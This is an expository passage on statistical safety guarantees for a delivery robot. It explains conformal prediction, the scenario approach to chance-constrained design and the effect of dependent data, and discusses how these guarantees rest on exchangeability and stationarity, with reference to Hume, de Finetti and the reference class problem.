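PAC bounds limit how often something goes wrong. The delivery robot also has to decide how much room to leave around each pedestrian, and conformal prediction can turn its past forecasting errors into a margin. Suppose its software forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the makers want a circle around the forecast that contains the pedestrian's true position 99% of the time. The version that engineers use most often, *split conformal prediction*, has five steps:

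1. Train the forecaster on one set of data, then freeze it.
2. Take 999 other encounters with pedestrians and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position in each. This distance is the *score*.
3. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 99% by 1,000 (the number of scores plus one) and round up if necessary. The result is 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.
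5. Around each new forecast, draw a circle with the threshold as its radius.

If the 990th smallest error was 0.8 metres, the robot plans to stay at least 0.8 metres from each forecast position.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Adding the next pedestrian's error to the 999 old ones gives 1,000 errors. If they are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so the new error has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each rank, from smallest to largest.

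The new error falls within the threshold exactly when its rank is 990 or lower. At rank 990, there are 989 old errors below it, so it is no larger than the 990th smallest of them. At rank 991, there are 990 below it, so it is too large. The chance that the circle contains the pedestrian is therefore 990/1,000, or 99%. (This assumes that no two errors are equal, but ties can only raise the coverage.)

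Because only the ranks matter, a bad forecaster gets the same 99% coverage as a good one, but with larger circles. A finite circle at 99% coverage requires at least 99 past errors. With 98, step 4 would select the 99th smallest error, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the robot has to allow for the pedestrian being anywhere.

Exchangeability restricts which errors the makers may use. Errors from the training data would be too small, because the forecaster was fitted to those encounters. Several forecasts about the same pedestrian would tend to go wrong together, so the makers should use only one per encounter. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a subtler mistake. If the makers keep whichever of two forecasters did better on the 999 encounters, the guarantee no longer holds for the one they kept, much as it fails for the best of 1,000 software versions.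 They need a separate set of encounters to make that choice.

Splitting the data leaves less of it for training. *Full conformal prediction* avoids the split by retraining the forecaster for every position the new pedestrian might take, with that position included in the training data. This treats the old and new encounters alike, so their scores are still exchangeable, but it takes far more computation. (A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average size of a loss instead of the frequency of misses.)

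If the robot passes 50 pedestrians on a trip, 99% coverage allows an average of one miss every two trips. Most of these misses would do no harm, because the pedestrian would step outside the circle but not into the robot's path. The conformal guarantee doesn't give a collision rate, so the makers still need to count collisions to estimate one.

### How much coverage varies

The 99% is an average over both the new pedestrian and the 999 old encounters. The makers have only one set of old encounters, and its errors may have been unusually small by chance, which would make all their later circles too small.

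For i.i.d. encounters, Angelopoulos and colleagues show exactly how coverage varies with the set of past errors used. If the scores have no ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, here with parameters 990 and 10. Its mean is 99% and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. About one set in twenty gives a true coverage below 98.4%.

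The makers can therefore be 95% confident that the circles miss at most about 1.6% of pedestrians. Nine of the 999 old errors lie above the threshold, and Clopper and Pearson's method gives exactly the same limit for nine failures in 999 trials. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, the makers should use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th.

Exchangeability alone does not support this stronger claim. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot's camera is well or badly aligned, and the alignment then stays fixed for the whole sequence. The errors are exchangeable, but no number of them would show how the forecaster performs with the other alignment.

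Full conformal prediction can fail even with i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, in large samples, nearly 1% of training sets lead to prediction sets that always miss the true value, even though coverage averaged over all training sets is still 99%. The researchers do not expect this failure with the scores that people use in practice, but the average guarantee alone cannot rule it out.

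### Where the misses fall

The 99% is also an average over every kind of encounter. This is called *marginal* coverage, while *conditional* coverage is the rate within a particular kind of situation. Suppose nine of the 999 pedestrians were running for a bus and the forecasts for all nine were more than two metres out, while the other 990 errors were 0.8 metres or less. The circle's radius, the 990th smallest error, is then at most 0.8 metres, so the circle misses all nine runners and nobody else. If later encounters follow the same pattern, overall coverage will be about 99.1%, but coverage for runners will be zero.

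The guarantee would be entirely valid, even though runners may be the pedestrians most likely to collide with the robot.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simple fix for groups that the makers can name in advance. They sort past encounters into groups and calculate a separate threshold for each, so that runners get circles based on the errors for other runners. Each group then has its own 99% guarantee. But each group needs at least 99 past errors, and if runners make up nine encounters in 999, collecting 99 of them would take about 11,000 encounters. The makers must also have thought to treat runners as a group. The guarantee therefore depends again on a list of possibilities, and anything missing from the list is protected only on average.

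When situations vary continuously, as speed, distance and light do, no useful method can guarantee 99% coverage in every exact situation, without any list, for every distribution. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. A method with this guarantee would have to give an infinitely large prediction set at least 99% of the time, even for a calm, predictable street.

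The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any exact situation and an absurd outcome, such as a pedestrian standing still now but 50 metres away in two seconds. It then constructs an imaginary world that is the same as the real one, except that with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ this exact situation arises and always leads to the absurd outcome. For its guarantee to hold there, the method must include the absurd outcome in its set for that situation at least 99% of the time.

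But a sample of $n$ encounters from the second world contains the special case with probability at most $n\epsilon$, and otherwise it looks just like a sample from the real world. The method must therefore include the absurd outcome almost as often in the real world as in the second, and we can make the difference as small as we like by shrinking $\epsilon$. The same argument works for every outcome, so the set has to include nearly all of them.

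A weaker aim is 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of encounters, including groups no one has identified. The makers can achieve this by raising overall coverage to 99.99%. Even if every miss fell in one such group, the miss rate within it would be at most 1%. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no distribution-free method can do much better than this crude approach.

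If errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.99% interval is only about 50% wider than a 99% one. The data requirement grows far more, because a finite threshold takes at least 9,999 past errors instead of 99. To protect groups as rare as one encounter in 10,000, the makers would need 999,999. With fewer, they would have to assume something about how people move in rare situations, and that assumption would be a partial model of the world.

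## Why must the scenario approach draw its scenarios independently?

Conformal prediction supplies one number, the radius of the circle around each pedestrian. The robot's makers also have to choose its top speed, its braking force, how long it waits at a kerb and other settings, perhaps ten in all. They want the quickest deliveries they can get, as long as the robot copes with at least 99% of the conditions it meets. Engineers call a requirement of this kind a *chance constraint*, and write the whole problem as

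$$\min_x \; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\{f(x,\xi) > 0\} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the design (the ten settings), $c(x)$ is the objective (the delivery time), $\xi$ stands for the uncertain conditions, and $f(x,\xi)$ is positive when the design fails in those conditions. The tolerated failure rate $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

Exact solutions are rarely possible. Geng and Xie (2019), in their review *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, explain that calculating the failure probability of even one design can take too much computing to be practical, and that the acceptable designs often form an irregular set that is hard to search. The makers also don't know the distribution of $\xi$.

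Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced the *scenario approach* in the mid-2000s to avoid these difficulties. The makers sample $N$ conditions, called scenarios, and a computer finds the best design that works in all of them. For the robot, a scenario could be a record of the light, the pavement and the movements of nearby people at one moment.

The makers need a formula for how the robot would have behaved in each snapshot with different settings. The method therefore still uses a model of the robot, and only the conditions come from the sample.

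The main attraction of the scenario approach is that the same data produce both the design and its guarantee (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*). Picking the best of 1,000 software versions on 3,000 simulated trips invalidated the simple limit on the collision rate. In the scenario approach, the makers pick from infinitely many designs, but the correction for this choice depends only on the number of settings.

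### Where the bound comes from

The standard theorem covers *convex* problems, where any blend of two designs that work in a scenario also works in that scenario. This may be true of speed and braking force, but not of steering. A robot can pass a bollard on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs into it.

Let $V$ be the chance that the chosen design fails in a new scenario. For a convex problem with $d$ settings and a unique best design, Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that

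$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The probability on the left is over the draw of the $N$ scenarios.

The number $d$ appears because very few scenarios affect the result. A *support scenario* is one whose removal would change the design. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for the scenario approach, gives the simple example of finding the smallest interval that contains a set of sampled points. The makers would face this problem if they chose a camera by finding the narrowest range of light levels that covers every snapshot. Two numbers define that range, and they depend only on the darkest and brightest snapshots, so the makers could delete all the others and still choose the same camera.

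With two settings, the possible designs form a plane. Each scenario rules out part of it, and the best remaining design usually lies at a corner where two boundaries cross. With ten settings, it usually lies where ten boundaries meet. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, implies that a convex problem with $d$ settings never has more than $d$ support scenarios.

Suppose the makers take one more snapshot after choosing the design. If the design fails in it, including that snapshot from the start would have changed the design, so it is a support scenario of the enlarged set of $N+1$ snapshots. At most $d$ of these can be support scenarios. If the snapshots are exchangeable, the newest is as likely as any other to be a support scenario, so the chance that the design fails in a new snapshot, averaged over samples, is at most $d/(N+1)$.

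This generalizes the ranking argument from conformal prediction, and the formulas match too. For $d = 1$, the bound is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same formula that gives the robot's limit of one collision in 1,000 trips. For larger $d$, the limit on $V$ equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for a design that was fixed in advance and failed $d-1$ times in $N$ trials, so each extra setting raises the limit as much as one extra failure in a test would.

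The averaging argument needs only exchangeability. To limit how bad the design from one unlucky sample can be, the theorem needs independent scenarios.

### How many scenarios are enough?

Geng and Xie give a formula for a sufficient number of scenarios,

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the sample misleads the makers. For ten settings, a failure rate of 1% and $\beta$ of one in a million, this gives $200 \times (13.8 + 10)$, or 4,764 scenarios. The formula is convenient but cautious, and solving the exact bound numerically brings the number down to about 3,260.

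As with the limit on collisions, raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the failure rate. Lowering $\beta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only about 1,400 scenarios, while a failure-rate limit of one in 10,000 would take about 476,000.

The makers may need fewer scenarios if the uncertain conditions restrict only a few of the settings. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017) prove in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* that the number of settings a constraint restricts can replace $d$. If the conditions on the street affected only three of the ten settings, 3,364 scenarios would be enough.

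A sample of 4,764 scenarios will often miss a rare hazard. An event with probability one in 10,000 has a $0.9999^{4764}$, or 62%, chance of not appearing in the sample. The resulting design may fail every time that event occurs, and the guarantee will still hold, because 0.01% is well below the permitted 1%.

Some applications can't tolerate so high a failure rate. In *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020) mention 5G communication systems that must fail no more than once in 100,000 times. They reduce the number of scenarios by sampling directly from extreme conditions. In one example with 15 variables and a permitted failure rate of one in 1,000, their method needs about 2,000 scenarios, compared with about 53,000 under the formula above and more than 200,000 under an early formula by Calafiore and Campi. This reduction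 depends on assuming that the risks follow a particular family of heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large losses are not especially rare, because otherwise they wouldn't know how to sample the extremes.

### Judging the design after seeing it

The number of support scenarios is often well below $d$, but the makers can't know this until they have solved the problem. A *wait-and-judge* certificate lets them count first and calculate the limit afterwards. Wooding and colleagues define the *complexity* $k$ of a design as the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would reproduce it and from which none can be dropped. For $k < N$, let $t$ be the solution between 0 and 1 of

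$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}\,t^{\,i-k} \;=\; \binom{N}{k}\,t^{\,N-k}.$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, the design then fails in a new scenario with probability at most $1-t$, whatever the distribution.

At one-in-a-million error, the limit is about 0.52% if three of the 4,764 snapshots determine the robot's settings and about 0.82% if ten do. The exact bound set in advance gives 0.68% for any design with ten settings, so waiting to count the scenarios that matter gives a lower limit when there are few and a slightly higher one when there are many.

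The certificate also covers designs that fail in some of the sampled scenarios. If a snapshot shows a van parked across the whole pavement, there might be no acceptable settings for it. The makers can let the design violate that snapshot's constraint and add a penalty to the objective. Each violated scenario then counts towards $k$.

### Snapshots from the same drive

Suppose someone copies a single snapshot 4,764 times and uses the copies to choose the camera. The narrowest range that covers them is a single light level. One scenario determines that range, so the wait-and-judge formula with $k = 1$ gives a limit of about 0.4% on the probability of failure, yet the camera would fail at almost every light level. Every copy has the right distribution, but the formula requires 4,764 independent scenarios and there is only one.

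Real data can have the same fault to a lesser degree. If the makers collect their snapshots on 40 independent drives, each drive supplies about 119 snapshots that share much the same weather, district and hour.

As with the 30 days of 100 trips each, the safe course is to treat each drive as a single scenario, in which the design has to work from start to finish. With $N = 40$, ten settings and the same confidence, the exact bound limits the failure rate to about 61% instead of 1%. At 95% confidence the limit is still 36% of drives, even though the makers have almost 5,000 constraints.

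Forty is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the actual data. It can be higher if dependence fades during a drive. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) compares the effective sizes with and without this assumption for $m$ recordings of $T$ steps each. The effective size is $m$ if nothing is assumed about fading, while the standard technique gives $mT/\kappa$ if dependence fades within about $\kappa$ steps.

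If a drive's conditions were effectively new every 20 snapshots, the robot's makers would have about 240 scenarios and a limit near 13%, plus an allowance for the remaining dependence. These figures show only the scale of the effect, because the comparison is about estimating parameters. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) uses several forms of effective sample size, depending on the quantity it bounds.

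### What mathematicians have proved for dependent scenarios

Dependence is easiest to handle when it stops completely after a known time. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) use this assumption in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*. If a process is stationary and observations more than $M$ steps apart are independent, engineers can keep every $(M+1)$-th observation and apply the ordinary bound to those, but they have to record $M+1$ times as much data.

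Dependence usually fades gradually. Statisticians measure it with a *mixing coefficient* $b(\ell)$, which describes how much the past can still change the probabilities of events at least $\ell$ steps ahead. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, gives the standard result that when $m$ blocks of data are separated by gaps of length $\ell$, the probability of any event differs by at most $(m-1)\,b(\ell)$ from its value if the blocks were independent. The makers can therefore use the ordinary bound and add this amount to $\beta$.

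The addition matters when $\beta$ is tiny. Suppose the coefficient starts at 1 and halves with every minute between snapshots. The makers would have to take the 4,764 snapshots 33 minutes apart, over about 109 days of continuous driving, to add less than one in a million to the error probability.

The makers don't always have to discard the data in between. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same idea to conformal prediction, but separates the observations only in the proof. The method itself uses all of them, though the added error remains.

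The harder problem is knowing the mixing coefficient, which Lauer (2023) observes in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* is difficult to determine or estimate in practice. Lauer notes that earlier scenario theory assumed independent scenarios, then argues that scenario bounds derived from learning theory hold unchanged for dependent ones, with no mixing coefficient. The copied snapshot is a counterexample, and it shows that such bounds need some limit on dependence. The copies form a stationary sequence in which each one has the correct distribution, yet the camera that fits them all fails in nearly every new snapshot.

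### The set of all possible conditions

Wooding and colleagues describe the scenarios as independent draws from a probability space, which includes "the set of all possible uncertainty realizations". Nobody has to write this set out. Garatti and colleagues assume that the space exists but say "no precise knowledge of it is required".

The set is harmless, since it can contain everything, including glass bus shelters. The restrictive assumption is that the probabilities attached to it are the same for the sampled scenarios and for every later trip. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls for samples from an "unknown, time-invariant distribution", and Geng and Xie assume that the distribution "exists and is fixed". (There are also versions for a whole set of allowed distributions, and *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) treats decisions that alter the distribution.)

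The shelter that the city puts up afterwards has probability zero under the distribution the makers sampled. A design's failures in zero-probability conditions don't raise $V$, so the guarantee gives no weight to anything that couldn't have happened during sampling, which is closure applied to a distribution instead of a list.

Geng and Xie remark that distributions are "just models of reality and exist only in our imagination". If so, the scenario approach has a world model, though a minimal one.

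Schildbach and colleagues defend sampling on the grounds that the worst-case limits and probability distributions used in other methods also come from finite experience, so one could argue that every such method ultimately relies on scenarios. This is a fair reply to anyone who would prefer a handwritten list of obstacles, but it is less persuasive against a model based on physics, because a robot's braking distance doesn't change when the city puts up a shelter.

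### Scenarios from catalogues and simulators

Engineers also use the word "scenario" for test cases they choose by hand, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, or low sun shining into the camera. The theorem does not apply to these cases. Schildbach and colleagues require the samples and the actual future conditions together to be independent and identically distributed. Cases picked for being difficult are not a random sample of future trips, so passing all 500 cases in a catalogue does not bound the failure rate on the street.

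A catalogue is still useful because the makers can deliberately include the one-in-10,000 event that a random sample of 4,764 would probably miss. They can also combine a catalogue with a random sample. The software by Wooding and colleagues lets engineers impose fixed constraints alongside the sampled ones, and the fixed constraints don't count towards the complexity. The robot's makers could require the design to pass every case in a catalogue fixed beforehand, then use random snapshots to limit how often it fails elsewhere.

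A simulator can use a random number generator to draw any number of independent scenarios, so the theorem applies exactly, but the guarantee then holds only for the simulated world. If the simulated city contains no glass, a million scenarios won't reveal that the robot can't detect glass.

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use simulated scenarios to verify a learned controller for a racing drone that has to overtake an opponent and reach a gate first. They sample pairs of nearby starting states and use the largest gap between the resulting paths as a bound on how far a small change at the start can alter the flight. From this they certify a region where the system can rely on the learned controller. Outside the region, the system tests the controller on fresh simulated flights in a ball around the nearest certified point, and shrinks the ball until every flight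 in a batch succeeds. If the drone is outside that ball too, a conventional controller takes over.

Each bound has only one variable, so 158 scenarios are more than enough to guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. The exact formula requires only 66. In simulated races from 500 starting conditions, the combined system succeeded more often than the alternatives that Smith and colleagues tried.

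They state that the 10% applies to the distributions they sampled, "not the closed-loop runtime distribution" of states the drone actually reaches while racing. They also leave open how to certify the whole procedure of shrinking and retesting, which raises the same concern as a team testing new versions of a robot until one passes. They leave tests on real drones for future work.

Some methods simulate or sample only part of the problem. In *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design*, Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023) assume that engineers know a system's equations of motion but not the distribution of its disturbances, such as wind acting on a vehicle. They sample the disturbances to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe for a given time. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario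 programming* (2025) uses scenarios to bound measurement noise while an algorithm tries new settings. Both methods rely on independent draws from the true noise distribution, and the first also relies on the equations being correct.

The makers can also use real data to check a simulator. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) fits a model whose predicted range of behaviour covers every measured test case. It then uses scenario theory to put an upper bound on the chance that a new, independent test case falls outside that range. The bound depends on how many scaling factors the method adjusts to fit the data.

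Suppose the real robot stays within its simulator's predicted range in 99% of conditions, and the design is safe across that whole range in 99% of conditions. The robot is then safe in at least 98% of conditions. Both 99% figures must refer to the same distribution of real conditions, so this check also depends on how the makers choose the test cases.

### Scenarios from a controller's own mistakes

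Zieglmeier and colleagues collect scenarios while the controller runs, so they don't need a separate simulator. Their controller uses recorded data to predict what the system will do next, and stores the error between each prediction and the next measurement. It then chooses control actions that would keep the system within its limits even if errors drawn at random from those stored occurred again.

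In a simulated Boeing 747 flown at the edge of its permitted range, the standard controller broke the limits 82 times during a 200-step test, while the scenario version never did. For a nonlinear system of two water tanks, the scenario version reduced the number of violations from 397 to 40.

The theorem doesn't certify these large improvements. By its count, the Boeing controller has up to 961 free variables. The formula would require nearly 195,000 scenarios to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% with a one-in-a-million chance of error, but the experiment used 50. With fewer scenarios than variables, the exact bound is 100%. Zieglmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is very conservative for this kind of controller and rely on the experiments to show that fewer scenarios work.

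The controller's picks are independent because it draws them at random from the store of errors, which held 400 in the Boeing test. Even with enough scenarios, though, the certificate would cover new errors only as far as the stored ones represent them. To keep the stored errors independent of one another, Zieglmeier and colleagues estimate $M$ from the correlation between errors at different times. For the tanks, they got $M = 2$ and kept every third error. But correlation detects only linear relationships, so uncorrelated errors may still depend on one another.

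In another version, the controller keeps replacing its old stored errors with new ones. When Zieglmeier and colleagues changed the noise and added a steady wind during a simulated flight, violations rose for a while, then fell as recent errors replaced the old ones. This controller had 11 violations over the whole flight, compared with 97 for the standard controller. This version is better suited to changing conditions, but it has no formal guarantee because the theorem requires the errors to be stationary.

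## What do exchangeability and stationarity rule out?

The collision limit, the conformal circles and the scenario bound all depend on future data coming from the same process that produced the sample. The argument below is that this assumption brings back the weakness of a written list in another form.

1. The limit of one collision in 1,000 trips is a result about one process, whatever produced the 3,000 test trips.
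2. To apply the limit to next year's trips, the makers must treat those trips as more of the same process.
3. If they are more of the same process, no new source of collisions will appear.
4. That is a claim about what can happen in the city, and the 3,000 trips do not establish it.
5. Makers who take the claim for granted give no weight to a city that changes. This is closure, applied to the process instead of the list of outcomes.

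### What de Finetti's theorem fixes

Step 1 also applies to conformal prediction, even though the method needs only exchangeability, a condition on the order of the trips. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea of exchangeability in *La prévision* (1937), proved that a long exchangeable sequence comes from a fixed process.

Write 1 for a trip that ends in a collision and 0 for a clean one, and suppose that the trips belong to an exchangeable sequence that could go on for ever. The probability of any particular record of $n$ trips with $k$ collisions is then

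$$\Pr(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $p$ is a possible collision rate and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over such rates. The record behaves as if someone had drawn one collision rate from $\mu$ at the start, and every trip had then ended in a collision with that probability, independently of the others. The camera whose alignment depends on a single coin toss is an example with two possible rates. Nobody has to know which rate was drawn, but there is only one, and it applies to the first trip and the millionth alike.

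(The theorem can fail for short sequences. The last card of a shuffled pack is certain once the other 51 are on the table, so the cards don't behave like independent draws. The first few cards nearly do.)

Suppose that 6,000 trips include ten collisions, all of them in the last 3,000 trips. Under exchangeability, every arrangement of the ten collisions is equally probable, so the chance that they all fall in the second half is about one in 1,030. The assumption treats this pattern as a coincidence and rules out the obvious explanation, that something changed after trip 3,000.

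De Finetti might have objected to step 4. He regarded probabilities as opinions, and *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) credits him with justifying the formula without appealing to objective chances. On this view, exchangeability describes what the makers believe, not what will happen in the city. But after 3,000 clean trips, makers with this belief must assign the same probability to a collision on trip 3,001 as on trip 1,000,000. Few people who know a city would do that. The council also wants information about the robot rather than its makers' opinions.

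Stationarity allows more than exchangeability does, because conditions may come and go as long as their long-run pattern stays the same. It permits wet spells but rules out trends. If a city puts up ten glass shelters a year and removes none, the number of shelters keeps rising, so it isn't stationary. If the city also removed ten a year, the number could be stationary, but the makers would need a record spanning many of these replacements to learn much about the effect.

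### Can the makers avoid a claim about the future?

They can avoid step 2 by limiting their claim to the shuffled list of 10,000 orders. Suppose the first 3,000 deliveries have no collisions. If nine orders on the full list were to end in a collision, the chance that all nine were among the remaining 7,000 would be about $0.7^9$, or 4%. So they can say with 95% confidence that at most eight of the remaining orders will end in a collision.

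The shuffle itself justifies this limit, provided that an order would turn out the same way whenever the robot delivered it.

The philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove hoped that a similar argument would justify learning from experience in general. They argued that most large samples closely match their population, so ours probably does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* records the objection that this works only if the sample is random. Defenders reply that it's enough to have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative. But nobody can draw at random from a population that includes next year's trips, and the makers do have reason to doubt that their sample is representative, because they know cities change.

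### Hume's problem and the choice of trips

Step 4 is a special case of an argument that David Hume published in 1739. Every inference from past to future assumes that the two resemble each other. Pure reasoning can't establish this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because an argument from experience already assumes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalize Hume's assumption.

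Nelson Goodman added a difficulty in 1955 with the word "grue", which describes an emerald that is green when observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds observed after it. The robot's record likewise fits "it never hits anything" and "it never hits anything before 1 January, then hits glass" equally well. A description that changes on a set date seems perverse for emeralds, but it is reasonable for the robot if a glass shelter opens on 1 January.

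Hume asked whether the future resembles the past at all. The makers have a narrower question to settle, which is what past trips a given future trip resembles. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 clean trips took place after dark, 150 in rain, and 12 in both. A trip on the next wet night belongs to all four groups:

| Group of past trips | Clean trips | Limit on the collision rate, at 95% confidence |
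|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| After dark | 300 | 1.0% |
| In rain | 150 | 2.0% |
| After dark and in rain | 12 | 22% |

All four limits can be correct for their own groups, but the council will want to know which one applies to tomorrow night.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) describe the same trade-off for life insurance in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. If an insurer considers only people identical to a customer called Alice, the group is empty. If it allows differences, it gets enough data, but it must choose which differences to ignore, and the estimate depends on that choice. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable data, but Williamson (2022) argues in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* that this principle faces formidable difficulties. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your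 problem too* that treating probabilities as opinions leads to another version of the problem.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about systems that make many predictions. If two models disagree clearly about a large number of people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong, and developers can use them to correct it. The robot's makers could compare two forecasts for wet nights this way once they had recorded enough wet nights. But the method needs outcomes from the group the models disagree about. If all the test trips took place in summer, the record contains no trips in snow and can't settle a disagreement about them. When the makers call the summer and winter trips exchangeable, they are choosing a reference class without any winter data to support the choice.

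### Models that expect surprises

Step 3 was the claim that no new source of collisions will appear. The hardest case for that claim is a kind of model that is exchangeable but still assigns some probability to things nobody has seen.

Zabell asks how anyone can rationally expect something they have never thought of. An example is meeting a giant panda in an unfamiliar region when nobody had considered the possibility, even to judge it impossible. Zabell's answer builds on a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 and on theorems that John Kingman published in 1978.

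Imagine an urn that contains one black ball with weight $\theta$. Each trip is a draw from the urn. If the black ball comes up, the robot has met a new kind of obstacle, and the ball goes back with another of an entirely new colour. If a coloured ball comes up, the robot has met a known kind, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Coloured balls have weight 1. After $n$ trips there are $n$ of them, so

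$$\Pr(\text{new kind on the next trip}) = \frac{\theta}{n+\theta}.$$

In this model, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is close to $\theta$. The robot's log has 30 such kinds, so the makers might set $\theta$ at 30. The chance of a new kind on the next trip is then 30/3,030, or about 1%, close to the Good–Turing estimate from the same log. The model predicts about 21 new kinds over the next 3,000 trips, but not what they will be.

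The makers can have such expectations because the model describes how trips group together without specifying the obstacles. If the robot meets a dog on trip 1, a pram on trip 2 and another dog on trip 3, the grouping is {1, 3} and {2}. A model of this sort is exchangeable if any two groupings with the same group sizes have the same probability. With $\theta = 1$, for example, the chance that trips 1 and 2 match and trip 3 is new is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The chance that trip 2 is new and trip 3 matches it is also 1/2 × 1/3.

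Kingman's theorem is the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for groupings instead of sequences. Every exchangeable model that could continue forever behaves as if the long-run frequency of each kind, including kinds not yet seen, were fixed at the start and every trip were then drawn independently. Some probability may also go to kinds that appear once and never again. Zabell points out that a new kind therefore either never returns or returns infinitely often.

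Suppose no rental scooter appeared on any of the 3,000 test trips. A company then puts thousands of them on the pavements, and from then on a scooter is the closest obstacle on 1% of trips. In an exchangeable model, a kind of obstacle with a long-run frequency of 1% also had that frequency during the test trips. The chance that it would fail to appear in all 3,000 is $0.99^{3000}$, or about one in 12 trillion. At most 100 kinds can be this common, so the chance that any of them went unseen is below one in 100 billion.

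Under the model, new kinds will therefore appear, but nearly all of them must be rare. The model practically rules out a kind that is absent for 3,000 trips and then becomes common, which is how new technology usually arrives in a city. It also practically rules out a jump in the rate of new kinds. With $\theta$ at 30, the next 100 trips should include about one new kind, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million.

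A more flexible rule lets each surprise raise the expectation of further surprises. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, works out what choices a person would make if their beliefs followed it. After $n$ trips and $k$ different kinds, the chance of a new kind is

$$\frac{\alpha k+\theta}{n+\theta},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\theta = 0$ and 100 kinds in the log, this again comes to 1% for the next trip. But over the next 297,000 trips it predicts about 300 further kinds, while the simpler rule with $\theta = 30$ predicts about 140. So even when two rules agree about tomorrow, they can differ by a factor of two in the long run.

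Schipper argues that exchangeable groupings are reasonable when each round of sampling works in a similar way, which is the assumption in dispute. In 1973, Theo Kuipers proposed a rule under which the chance of something new never falls to zero. Schipper notes that this rule is inconsistent with exchangeable groupings.

Step 3 was therefore too strong. New sources of collisions may appear, but only as often as the sampled process would produce them. The collision limit also allows other changes, because it depends only on the collision rate. If a glass shelter opens in the same week that a badly lit alley closes, the rate may not change. Step 3 should be that nothing will raise the collision rate above its level during the tests. This is still a claim about the city that the tests can't establish.

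### Is this closure as bad as a list?

Defenders of sampling can fairly reply that assuming a closed process excludes much less than assuming a closed list of obstacles, because the collision limit also covers unlisted obstacles that were in the city during the tests.

But the list is the weaker assumption in one respect. The proof that the robot will be stationary in any collision with a moving obstacle doesn't depend on how many obstacles there are. Doubling the number of prams may therefore invalidate the collision limit but not the proof, while the new shelter can invalidate both.

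Another reply is that all learning from experience needs an assumption like this, so it is unfair to hold it against these methods in particular. The mathematics supports the premise. If the makers considered every possible sequence of clean trips and collisions equally likely, then even after 3,000 clean trips they would put the chance of a collision on the next trip at one half. The *no-free-lunch theorems* in machine learning generalize this result by showing that no learning method does better than guessing when averaged over all possible sequences with equal weight.

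Bayesian reasoning doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Colin Howson, who defended it as a logic of induction, accepted that conclusions about the world require premises about the world: "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out". De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, goes further, arguing that even the Bayesian rule for updating beliefs has no justification independent of the beliefs one starts with. Proofs from a world model also rely on an assumption, such as that brakes will work tomorrow as they do today.

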